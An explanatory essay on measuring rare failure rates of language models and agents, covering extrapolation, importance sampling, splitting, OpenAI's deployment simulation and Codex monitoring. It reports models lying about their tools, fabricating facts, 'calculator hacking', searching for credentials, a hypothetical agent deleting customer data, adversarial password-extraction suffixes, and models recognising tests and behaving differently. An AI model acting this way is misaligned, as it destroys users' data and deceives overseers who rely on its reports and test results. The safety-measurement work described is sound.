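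With ten points and a deployment 100 times larger than the test, this bias averages about 1.5 times the tail's slope. The slope is the rise in score when tasks become e (about 2.7) times rarer. If the slope in the database example is correct, a forecast of 0.28 for the worst of 100,000 tasks would correspond to a true value of about 0.19. The bias grows as the forecast extrapolates further, which fits what Jones and colleagues saw in their red-teaming experiment. Estimating the test scores' rarity differently can remove the average bias, but not the random scatter around it.

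C is the *curvature term*, which arises when the true tail is not straight. The forecast is too high if the scores level off among the rarest inputs, and too low if they rise faster and faster.

G, the *occupancy term*, covers a rare kind of high-risk input that appears in deployment but not in the test. It is subtracted because it always makes the forecast too low, and it can be much larger than the other two terms.

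### The cluster that the test misses

Suppose 1 task in 10,000 involves a live database that someone has labelled as a test copy, and the agent always deletes data on these tasks. The chance that a random sample of 1,000 tasks contains none of them is

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 90%

About 100 of a day's million tasks will be of this kind, and they would fail every time. If the company measured only the other tasks, even perfectly, it could find that their scores lie on a straight line and forecast that the worst task of the day fails 44% of the time. Similarly, lakes often have a layer where the temperature drops abruptly, and readings taken above that layer would not reveal the drop.

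Rerunning the same tasks does not help. If the company had used its 100,000 runs on 100,000 different tasks instead of repeating 1,000, the sample would almost certainly have included some of the mislabelled databases. These would have caused about ten deletions, on top of the 26 or so from other risky tasks.

Even a test that includes tasks from the cluster may not produce a good forecast. If only one or two of the ten highest scores came from the cluster, they would tilt the line unpredictably. For the line to describe the cluster itself, all ten should come from it. If the cluster makes up 1 in 10,000 tasks, the company would need to test about 157,000 tasks for a 95% chance of including at least ten from the cluster, and by then it would have seen the deletions directly.

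If a sample of 1,000 tasks contains none from a particular cluster, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the cluster makes up less than 3 in 1,000 tasks. The forecast gives no more assurance than this about a cluster missing from the sample, unless common tasks provide information about rare ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum found that the forecast can also be too low on real prompts. They used prompts labelled toxic in WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations between people and a chatbot, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models they tested. In one example, which they chose for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was about 60 times too low.

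Forecasts for real prompts can also be too high, as they were for some other measures of WildChat conversations, such as reply length. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest that these scores have a natural ceiling and that the forecast line rises above it.

### Training a model to fail predictably

No forecaster can infer how a model will behave on a rare cluster of inputs from common inputs that carry no information about that cluster. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore try changing the model to make its rare failures easier to forecast. For severe harms, they prefer extrapolation to importance sampling because deliberately causing many such failures could be dangerous, even in a test.

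During training, the researchers repeatedly split a large set of inputs randomly into a small "fit" set and a large "deployment" set. They forecast the worst deployment scores from the fit set, measure the error, and adjust the model to reduce it. Without restrictions, this training could improve the forecast by making the model worse, for example by raising the risk of ordinary inputs to match that of rare ones. Their main method therefore blocks any adjustment that works by raising an input's risk score. They also penalise changes to the model's normal behaviour.

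In Schwarzer and Niekum's language-model experiment, a small Qwen3 model plays a game in which it must keep a password secret. They trained the model on 33 passwords and tested it on 7 others. Most prompts use ordinary tricks to extract the password, but 0.32% carry a suffix that a search algorithm has optimised to make the model reveal it. A fit set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing no optimised prompts, while a deployment set of 891 usually contains at least one.

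Training reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. The forecast probability was typically off by a factor of more than 50 before training and less than 2 afterwards. Two simpler approaches were training the model directly to leak less and correcting the forecasts afterwards without changing the model. Even together, they reduced the squared error by less than a factor of 6. Both kinds of training lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude.

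The other experiment used an agent that moves around a grid to reach a goal. About 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps, so a fit set of 96 layouts usually included no such layout. The advantage of training for predictability was less clear here. Training for predictability reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, and ordinary training for better performance reduced it by a factor of 15. When Schwarzer and Niekum also corrected the forecasts afterwards, the factors were 52 and 26, respectively. Training for predictability improved the agent's worst result more than ordinary training did.

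A model can have a predictable tail and still be unsafe. For example, a model that leaks its password on almost every prompt is easy to forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum saw a similar effect when they stopped blocking adjustments that raised risk and kept the same split throughout training. The squared forecast error on new passwords fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest leak probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The safety improvement in their main experiment therefore depended on the restrictions they added. Developers should report the forecast risk as well as the forecast's accuracy.

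The score can also improve without the model becoming safer. In the password game, the score was the probability that the first word of the reply was the password, so a model could lower it by leaking the password later. To check for this, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from each of the original and trained versions of a larger model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies, including 170 where it appeared only after the first word, and the trained model leaked it in none. If those replies were independent, the 95% upper bound on the trained model's leak rate for such prompts would be about 3.7 in 10,000. This is reassuring, but the sample is too small to confirm the minute probabilities implied by the first-word scores.

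A gentler version of the method, meant for developers who want to change the model as little as possible, reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. In earlier attempts on these prompts, the main method and direct safety training had both ruined the model's replies.

All the new test sets contained the same kinds of input as the training sets, so the experiments do not show that training would make an unfamiliar cluster predictable. Training also requires scores for a deployment-sized set of inputs. The database company would have to collect and score those tasks before its first release, and it could then look for deletions among them directly. Schwarzer and Niekum expect the method to be most useful when a developer needs many later forecasts from small samples, for example as new sets of tasks arrive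 during deployment.

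## Can a very low rate be measured at feasible cost?

A forecast from common failures misses any rare failure that has a different cause. Measuring the low rate directly avoids extrapolation, but plain sampling soon becomes too expensive. After n independent runs, the observed fraction k/n has a standard error of about √(p/n). Dividing by p gives

relative error ≈ 1/√(np)

Measuring a failure rate with an error of 10% takes about 100 failures, however rare they are. The expected number of failures in n runs is np, so at a rate of 1 in 100,000, this takes about 10 million runs. Kim, Gu and colleagues reach the same figure in a summary of their work on "five-nines" reliability (99.999% success). If each test run of the database agent cost ten cents, the measurement would cost $1 million, and halving the error would cost another $3 million.

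A rough estimate takes fewer runs. To have a 95% chance of estimating the failure rate p to within a factor of ten, the company needs only enough runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. That is about 3/p runs, or 300,000 if the rate is 1 in 100,000 and 3 billion if it is 1 in a billion.

### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* draws runs from an altered process in which failures are common, and then corrects for the alteration. Let P(y) be the probability that the original agent produces a complete run y, and Q(y) the probability that the altered process does. Let F(y) be 1 if y is a failure and 0 if it is not. The failure rate is the total probability of all failing runs:

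p = Σ P(y) F(y)

Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(y) gives

p = Σ Q(y) · [P(y)/Q(y)] · F(y)

The right-hand side is an average over runs drawn from Q, in which each failure counts as P(y)/Q(y) instead of 1. This ratio is the run's *weight*. To estimate p from n altered runs, the company adds up the weights of the failures and divides by n. The estimate is correct on average if Q can produce every failing run that P can.

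Suppose every run ends in either a deletion or a safe finish. The original agent deletes data in 1 of 10,000 runs and the altered agent in half of its runs, so each deletion by the altered agent has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If 100 altered runs contain 53 deletions, the estimate of the original agent's deletion rate is 53 × 0.0002/100, or 1.06 in 10,000. The number of deletions typically varies by about 5 either way, so the error is about 10%. Plain sampling would need a million runs for the same precision.

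The example is artificial, because anyone who could compute that weight would already know the answer. With a language model, the weight can be computed without knowing the answer. A model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Multiplying the tokens' probabilities gives the probability of one output, but nobody can add up the probabilities of all the failing outputs, because there are too many. Yang and colleagues note that even GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, has about 10^47 possible outputs of ten tokens.

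False flags remain a problem with importance sampling. In the example, a safe run has a weight of about 2, which is 10,000 times the weight of a deletion. If the grader wrongly flags one safe run among the 100, the estimate rises to about 200 times the true rate. People would have to check the flagged runs with the largest weights before trusting the result.

### When a few weights decide the result

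Now suppose the agent can lose data in two ways, and the alteration makes only one of them common.

| Cause of the loss | Original probability | Altered probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the wrong table | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 | 0.00002 |
| Overwriting a table | 9 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 |

The true rate is 1 in 10,000. The company does 1,000 altered runs, with a 90% chance that none overwrites a table. In that case, it records about 500 deletions with tiny weights and estimates a rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times too low. If a single overwritten table appears, it adds 0.9/1,000 to the estimate, making it about nine times too high. Each test therefore gives an estimate that is far off, although the average over many such tests is correct.

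Yang and colleagues give a formula that separates the two sources of error:

(relative error)² = (1/n) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

Here r is the failure rate of the altered process. The χ² term measures how much its mix of failures differs from the original mix, and it is zero when the proportions match. In the two-outcome example, r is ½ and χ² is 0, so 100 runs give an error of 10%. With two causes of data loss, χ² is about 4,050, and the company would need about 810,000 runs for the same error. Plain sampling needs a million, so making the agent fail half the time reduces the number of runs by only about 19%.

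The bad result can also look very precise. In nine tests out of ten, the observed weights are all equal, and the estimated error from 500 failures in 1,000 runs is only 3%. Yang and colleagues warn that the weights of observed failures cannot prove that the altered process covers the unobserved ones. If the altered agent never overwrites a table, the estimate settles at 1 in 100,000 no matter how many runs the company does.

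### Estimates for a single prompt

Most recent methods fix one prompt and estimate how often the model fails on it, which is the elicitation probability from the earlier sections. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests and sampled 10,000 replies to each request. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most probable reply, it complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 replies, it did so at least once for 74% of them, most of which would have looked safe in an ordinary test.

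The researchers then shifted each model's internal activity towards harmful replies and reweighted the results. They could also blend in the original model's token probabilities so that every reply the original can give remains possible. Estimates from 1,000 replies by the shifted models generally agreed with counts from 10,000 replies by the original models. Across the experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, with the largest reductions where failures were rarest.

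This comparison is imprecise for the lowest rates it covers. It leaves out every request that had no harmful replies among its 10,000 plain replies. A measured rate of 1 in 10,000 is based on a single harmful reply, which is consistent with a 220-fold range of rates. The paper also lists some far lower estimates, including one of about 5 in a trillion, which could not be confirmed by counting failures in any feasible number of replies.

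Yang and colleagues checked much lower rates by choosing harmless events whose probability they could calculate with little computation. One kind was the appearance of a given word anywhere in a short text. At each position, they recorded the probability that the model would write the word there for the first time, and added these up. Every run therefore contributes information, even if the word never appears. For the rarest events, at around 1 in a billion, this gave reference values with an error of about 1%.

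Yang and colleagues train the altered model with a method called Iterative Unalignment, which rewards progress towards the event and penalises departures from the original model's token probabilities. They tested it on GPT-2 Small and on Gemma-2, which has about 2.6 billion parameters. For 50-token texts from GPT-2 Small and rates between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, about 1,100 altered runs were typically enough for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten. Plain sampling needed about 92 million runs. With training included, the saving was about 950-fold.

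Iterative Unalignment requires training, which makes it inefficient for more common events. For one sequence of words with a probability of 1 in 390, it took about 59 times as much computation as plain sampling. Among the word sequences tested, it began to take less computation than plain sampling at a probability somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 33,000. For ten-token texts, it also needed about four times as many samples on Gemma-2 as on GPT-2 Small, which suggests that the method may be harder to use on larger models.

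The greater difficulty is choosing a training signal. When the target is a word, the obvious signal is the word's own probability. Data loss has no signal that simple, and Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding a necessary step, such as issuing a delete command. If the database company did this, its altered agent would learn to delete tables and would rarely overwrite them. The estimate in the example above would then miss 90% of the failures. The penalty for departing from the original model cannot recover a kind of failure that the training signal leaves out.

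### Reweighting and extrapolation compared

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) reports this problem in code written by Qwen3-8B, which the researchers had trained further to write securely. Their method, ALE, uses the token probabilities of an earlier and a later version of the model to construct a series of altered models, indexed by a setting α. Setting α to −1 gives the later, safer version, and setting it to 0 gives the earlier one. Failures generally become more common as α rises above 0.

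ALE takes a batch of runs at one high setting, α*, and makes two estimates from it. One reweights the failures as above. The other assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line between α* and the setting of interest, β:

p(β) = p(α*) · e^((β − α*)s)

The slope s would normally require tests at several settings. ALE gets it from one, because the token probabilities show how quickly each failing output becomes more probable as α rises. Writing P_α(y) for the probability of output y at setting α,

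s = average over failures of d ln P_α(y)/dα, at α = α*

Suppose 12% of runs fail at α = 4, and the slope is 2. The safer version is five units away, so its estimated rate is 0.12 × e^(−10), or 5.4 in a million. If the slope were 10% steeper, the estimate would be 2 in a million. Over this distance, a small error in the slope or any bend in the line can change the estimate greatly.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts for 41 failure rates, each based on at least five observed failures. The straight-line estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 of them, and the lowest rates were a few in 100,000. Each batch contained 1,024 graded runs. The method also needed ungraded runs to choose α*, and for short pieces of code these outnumbered the graded runs by more than two to one.

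On longer code, reweighting sometimes failed badly. On one task, the safer model failed in 1.2 of every 10,000 runs, but none of its faulty programs appeared among the altered model's failures. The reweighted estimate was about 77 times too low, and even the upper end of its 95% interval was 50 times too low. The straight-line estimate was only 1.3 times too high. On the same task, the altered model reproduced 90% of the failures of the earlier, less safe version. For that version, the reweighted estimate was 1.3 times too high and the straight-line estimate was five times too high.

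ALE uses the straight-line estimate as its main result and the reweighted estimate as a cross-check. The cross-check is sensible, but both estimates can be wrong in the same direction. For a failure with a true rate of 8 in 100,000, the straight-line estimate was about 8 times too low and the reweighted estimate about 24 times too low. Reichherzer and colleagues could explain these errors only because they had direct counts for comparison, which a developer who needs ALE will not have.

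### From one prompt to many

The database company wants the average failure rate across all its tasks, and testing one task reveals little about it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* also measured how much wording matters by having another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful reply rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% under the worst rewording.

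The company can also apply importance sampling to the tasks, without altering the agent. The agent described earlier deletes data in 1 of 100 jobs with write access to a live database, and such jobs make up 1% of its work. The company fills half of a 10,000-job test with write-access jobs and gives each of their failures a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. It should see about 50 deletions, which give a rate of 1 in 10,000 with an error of 14%. Plain sampling would need 500,000 jobs for the same precision.

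The precision depends on assuming that the other jobs are safe. The test includes 5,000 jobs without write access, and even if none of them fails, their failure rate could still be as high as 6 in 10,000 by the rule of three. These jobs make up 99% of the work, so they could account for far more deletions than the jobs the company concentrated on. Oversampling suspicious tasks measures the known danger well, but it leaves fewer runs for estimating the risk from everything else.

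Kim and colleagues found that failures can be concentrated enough for this to be worthwhile. They generated large families of school mathematics problems by changing the numbers in a template. On one template, about 82% of the failures by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite came from certain values, such as those that required multiplying 35 by 43. Sampling such inputs more often cut the number of runs needed by a factor of up to 156. They don't explain why particular numbers cause trouble, so a developer would have to search for the dangerous inputs again in each new kind of task.

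Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton introduced low-probability estimation for language models in 2024. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes their set-up. A model with one, two or four layers always writes its most probable next token, and the aim is to estimate how often a random input makes that token a particular target. To get reference values, Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight distributions. At a rate of 1 in a billion, a sample of that size yields only about four failures, and the estimated rate has an error of nearly 50%.

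Wu and Hilton tried importance sampling over inputs, but it often found no input that produced the target and so gave an estimate of zero. They also tried a method that splits the model's internal activity on each input into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so n inputs yield n² artificial cases. This method treats the parts as independent, which they are not, and Parulekar and Liu found that it overestimates the rarest probabilities.

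### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Parulekar and Liu's own method uses *splitting*, which breaks a rare event into more common stages. Suppose 1 in 100 of the agent's runs reaches the point of editing a live table, and 1 in 100 of those then deletes data. The overall rate is the product, 1 in 10,000. The company could save the state of each run that reaches the live table and restart from there many times. If the risk of deletion is similar across the saved states, 10,000 runs for each stage would give an error of about 14%. Plain sampling would need 500,000 runs to achieve the same error.

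*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* applies splitting to models that testers can reach only through an interface. Its method, RareTrap, needs only the text of the replies and a score for how severe each one is. In one experiment, it estimated how often random prompts would make Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce at least 20,000 tokens. The longest tenth of the first replies had at least 878 tokens. RareTrap then searched for more prompts that passed this limit, took the longest tenth of the new replies, and repeated the process with limits of 1,719 and 8,118. About a third of the last set reached 20,000, so the estimated rate was

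0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 3.35 in 10,000

This took 3,700 runs, in which plain sampling would find about one such reply on average. In four settings with open models, the average of five RareTrap estimates fell within the 95% interval from plain sampling. The paper claims accuracy only within the range of those comparisons.

These rates are for artificial prompts. RareTrap builds each prompt from a random point in the space that another model uses to represent tokens. A safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude. For one open model, using a different model to generate the prompts changed the estimated rate of severe repetition from about 5% to 0.09%. The paper presents its results as controlled comparisons between models, not as estimates of how often a behaviour occurs in use.

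Splitting also needs a measure of how close a safe run came to failing. Failures defined by length or repetition provide one naturally, but permanent deletion often doesn't, because an agent may go from a harmless state to a complete loss in one command. A score based only on the outcome can't guide the search.

### How should anyone score an estimator?

Before relying on any of these methods, a developer would want to compare them on events with known rates. The choice of error measure can determine which method looks best. Under the common squared relative error, an estimate that is ten times too high scores 81, while an estimate of zero scores 1. Yang and colleagues found that this measure showed the largest improvement over plain sampling for the event with the worst estimates, because nearly all of those estimates were far too low. They instead measure error on a logarithmic scale, where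 estimates ten times too high and ten times too low count equally and an estimate of zero has infinite error.

An infinite penalty makes it impossible to average a method's scores if it ever returns zero. Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite. For a true rate p and an estimate p̂, it is

loss = ∫ (from p to p̂) (t − p)/(t + ε)^a dt

The small number ε keeps the loss finite at zero, and the parameter a sets how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. With a = 1.5 and a negligible ε, an estimate that is too low by some factor has the same loss as one that is too high by that factor. With a = 2, an estimate ten times too low has 4.8 times the loss of one ten times too high.

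The ranking of the two best methods depended on the choice of a. With a = 1.5, Parulekar and Liu's splitting method beat Wu and Hilton's recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer one. With a = 2, the recombination method won because it tended to overestimate, so it incurred the heavier penalty for underestimates less often. Underestimating the rate of catastrophic failures is usually worse than overestimating it, so a method with a larger average error could still be safer.

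### Which methods work on agents?

The table compares the methods. The lowest rates apply to the events the researchers tested, most of which were much simpler than a destructive action.

| Method | Rate it estimates | Access needed | Lowest rate checked | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered internal activity, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* | One prompt | Model weights | About 1 in 10,000 | Misses failures that the altered model rarely produces |
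| Iterative Unalignment, Yang and colleagues | One prompt | Model weights, plus training | About 1 in a billion | The training signal ignores a kind of failure |
| ALE, Reichherzer and colleagues | One prompt | Token probabilities from two versions of the model | A few in 100,000 | The line bends, or reweighting misses failures |
| Activity-based splitting, Parulekar and Liu | Population of random inputs | Internal activity | About 1 in a billion | Its model of the internal activity is wrong |
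| RareTrap, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* | Population of artificial prompts | Replies only | Four comparisons; lowest estimate about 2 in 10,000 | The prompts are unlike real use, or severity has no useful scale |
| Sampling failure-prone inputs, Kim and colleagues | Population of generated maths problems | Answers only | Aims at 1 in 100,000 | Overlooks dangerous inputs outside the ones it favours |

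None of these methods has been shown to work on an agent that acts over many steps. RareTrap measured replies of 20,000 tokens or more, but each was a single reply to one prompt. Yang and colleagues used texts of 10 to 50 tokens, ALE was tested on short code, and Wu and Hilton's problem concerns a single token.

Importance sampling would not require the company to model how its database responds to commands, because the database behaves the same way in both processes and its probabilities cancel out of the weight. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* gives the corresponding formula for conversations, in which the weights of all the model's turns multiply together, but reports no experiment with it. This multiplication makes long runs a serious obstacle. Suppose the original and altered models' probabilities typically differ by 5% at each token, independently. After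 50 tokens, the weights would typically vary by a factor of about 1.4. After 10,000 tokens, or 50 steps of 200 tokens each, they would vary by a factor of about 150, and a handful of runs would determine the estimate.

Reweighting tasks avoids this growth because a task's weight depends only on how often the task occurs in the test and in real work. The company could do this with its agent today, using only its records of customer jobs. It would still pay for every full run, and any danger it had not thought to oversample would be as hard to measure as before.

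## How well have rates from tests predicted behaviour in use?

Every estimate so far describes the situations the company tested and the agent's behaviour during the test. Either can change after release. Suppose the work falls into several kinds of job, where kind i makes up a share wᵢ of all runs and fails at a rate rᵢ. The overall failure rate is

p = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

The shares change if customers bring work that differs from what the company tested, which statisticians call *distribution shift*. In the earlier example, the database agent deletes data only in jobs with write access to a live database. If customers come to trust the agent and the share of such jobs rises from 1% to 5%, p rises from 1 to 5 in 10,000, even though the agent hasn't changed.

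The rates within each kind change if the model recognises that it is being tested (*evaluation awareness*) and behaves differently as a result. For example, an agent that notices made-up customer names might check every command twice during the test, and so delete data in 1 of 1,000 write-access jobs there but 1 of 100 in use. More test runs would make the estimate of the test rate more precise without bringing it closer to the rate in use.

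### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to reduce both problems with *deployment simulation*, which starts from conversations people had with an earlier model. The researchers pick a user's message at random, remove everything after it, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. They audit the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. A grading model with fixed instructions then counts the known kinds, and the resulting rate is the forecast. After release, the same grader examines real conversations with the new model.

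Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested how well rates from simulated deployment predicted rates in real use for four OpenAI chat models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real outcomes. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

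The researchers also compared the simulation with OpenAI's standard test of *challenging prompts*, real prompts that earlier models had answered badly. The table shows some of the results. The challenging-prompt column gives the share that GPT-5.4 answered unsafely, and the other columns give cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Challenging prompts | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
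|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Lying about tools | not covered | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | not covered | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | not covered | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Rates from challenging prompts are usually far higher than rates in ordinary use, as one would expect from how OpenAI chose the prompts. GPT-5.4 failed on 16.9% of the violence prompts but in only about 14 of 100,000 real replies, so the test rate was more than 1,200 times the rate in use. Across the seven kinds of misbehaviour with a test rate above 0.0%, the test rate was about 60 to 1,200 times the rate in use. The test can also underestimate misbehaviour. It recorded 0.0% for extremism and for non-violent wrongdoing, but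 both occurred in use.

### How good were the forecasts?

The most widely quoted result is about predicting whether a misbehaviour becomes more or less common with a new model. Where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and challenging prompts did so in 7 of 13 (54%). The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the percentages without the counts.

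The two-sided 95% intervals are wide because there are so few cases: 64% to 99.8% for the simulation and 25% to 81% for challenging prompts. Three of the six misses for challenging prompts were ties, because the extremism prompts produced a rate of 0.0% for every model and so could not predict a change in either direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and challenging prompts 7 times out of 10. The simulation seems better, but 92% against 54% probably overstates the difference. The simulation also covers kinds of misbehaviour for which OpenAI had no challenging prompts. Across all 20 kinds, it predicted 84% of the larger changes correctly.

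A company that multiplies a rate by a million runs cares more about the size of the forecast than its direction. For GPT-5.4, the median error was a factor of about 1.5, and 15 of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two. The other five were all underestimates.

Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 gives about the same median error as the simulation, roughly 1.5. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat this assumption overall, but their formal test did not support the prediction (p = 0.66). The simulation did better where behaviour had changed, with the smaller error for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. For example, it correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools roughly three times as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation is therefore useful as a warning of changes, although nobody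 knows before release which rates will change.

The worst forecast, 21 times too low, was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. To find out why, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 in the simulator on real user conversations with GPT-5.4. The rate was still far too low, so differences between the old and new conversations could not be the main cause. The simulator did not reproduce the conditions of real use, probably because it generated replies through different software. OpenAI has since fixed this. With a perfect simulator, the largest error for any kind of behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

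Misbehaviour rates for the same model varied from week to week, so a forecast that was accurate one week could be wrong the next. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next. Some of it came from changes to the model's standing instructions. The deletion rate that a company measures in its agent's first week of release may therefore differ from the rate for the year.

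### How rare a failure can the simulation detect?

Williams and colleagues calculated the lowest rate they could rule out for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their audit would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. Allowing for up to ten unknown kinds and a 5% overall chance of missing one, they put the threshold at 2.9 in 100,000, or about 1 in 35,000. A misbehaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample on average. They found no new kind, but a database agent that ran a million times a day and failed at just below the threshold rate would still delete data almost 29 times a day.

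Little evidence supports the assumption that the audit notices everything that occurs ten times. The main evidence is that the audit, applied in retrospect to a simulation of GPT-5.1, would have discovered calculator hacking before release, but that behaviour was fairly common.

For known kinds of misbehaviour, the number of simulated replies limits how low a rate can be forecast reliably. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 drew on a set of about 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2. If none of 200,000 replies showed a misbehaviour, the 95% upper bound on its rate would be 1.5 in 100,000. The forecasts became unreliable near that level. The two lowest, for extremism and calculator hacking, correspond to only two or three flagged replies in a sample of that size, and they had the two largest errors. This is partly a selection effect, because a forecast that is much too low will tend to be among the lowest.

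Catastrophes are likely to be rarer than this. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. They suggest oversampling dangerous conversations and reweighting the results, but this helps only with dangers that someone has thought of.

Larger samples would not remove every limitation. Conversations with an older model cannot show what a new model will do with tools the older one lacked. The chat study simulated one reply at a time and left out business customers, programmers' direct access to the models, coding agents and conversations with attached files. All 20 kinds of misbehaviour concern what a chatbot writes or how it reports its work, so none resembles an agent destroying a customer's records.

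Outside testers are also limited because they can't see recent private conversations. When Williams and colleagues used the public WildChat collection instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.4. They still correctly predicted the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time.

### The Codex forecast

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because each command can change files or services that the next command depends on. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the developer wants to forecast. OpenAI therefore uses a second language model to generate plausible responses to the agent's commands. This tool simulator has access to the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and past tool responses. It also has read-only access to some network services.

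To check how realistic the simulations were, Williams and colleagues showed a judging model pairs of real and simulated runs by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had it pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with them, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. GPT-5.4 also misbehaved at similar rates in real work and in simulated versions of it. The researchers published forecasts for the next model, GPT-5.5, but did not compare them with its actual behaviour.

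OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies this method to 54,218 tasks that the company's staff had given to Codex. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continued every task from the same point, and a monitoring model graded the severity of any misaligned behaviour from 1 to 4. Severity 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Severity 4 is behaviour that belongs to a broader misaligned plan.

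| Severity | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 13.62% of tasks | 19.46% of tasks |
| 3 or above | 34 flags (43 to 88 per 100,000) | 73 flags (106 to 169 per 100,000) |
| 4 | 0 flags | 0 flags |

The ranges in the table are two-sided 95% intervals calculated from the counts. They do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI puts the reduction at 53%, and if the flags were independent, the interval around that figure would run from about 30% to 70%. However, flags for searching for passwords and other credentials were more common with Astra.

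The zero for severity 4 is much weaker evidence. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound is 5.5 in 100,000, which would allow up to 55 such events a day at a million runs a day. That bound also assumes that the monitor recognises every such plan. OpenAI says the monitor has assigned severity 4 only by mistake or in cases that staff created to test it.

OpenAI describes the results as an additional signal about risk inside the company and cautions that they don't directly measure safety for customers, whose work differs. The card's change log, which runs to 29 September 2026, lists no comparison with Astra's actual behaviour in Codex. The agent forecasts therefore lack the kind of check that exposed the error for calculator hacking, a behaviour that also involves tools. Until someone makes that comparison, the ratio between the two models' rates is more trustworthy than either rate alone,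 because a fault in the simulator would probably affect both models similarly.

### When the model recognises the test

Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 can tell a test from real use by giving it complete transcripts of its own earlier runs and asking whether each came from an evaluation. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the runs from traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The obvious clues were in the format, such as exam-style questions. The model classified simulated conversations as evaluations at a rate close to that for real ones.

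A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about whether it is being tested while it works. The researchers therefore also searched the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Alignment tests check whether a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. In between 1.2% and 26.8% of runs of these tests, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

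A simple calculation gives a sense of how much this might matter. Suppose the model recognises the test in a share a of runs and never fails in those runs, while in the rest it fails at its true rate, p. The measured rate is then (1 − a)p, so

p = measured rate / (1 − a)

In the Codex simulation, Astra's chain of thought showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs, so the correction would be only about 11%. The figure was 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% for the original work, which came from several models. Awareness that the models wrote down doesn't explain Astra's advantage, because Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol when OpenAI left out every task where either model had shown awareness.

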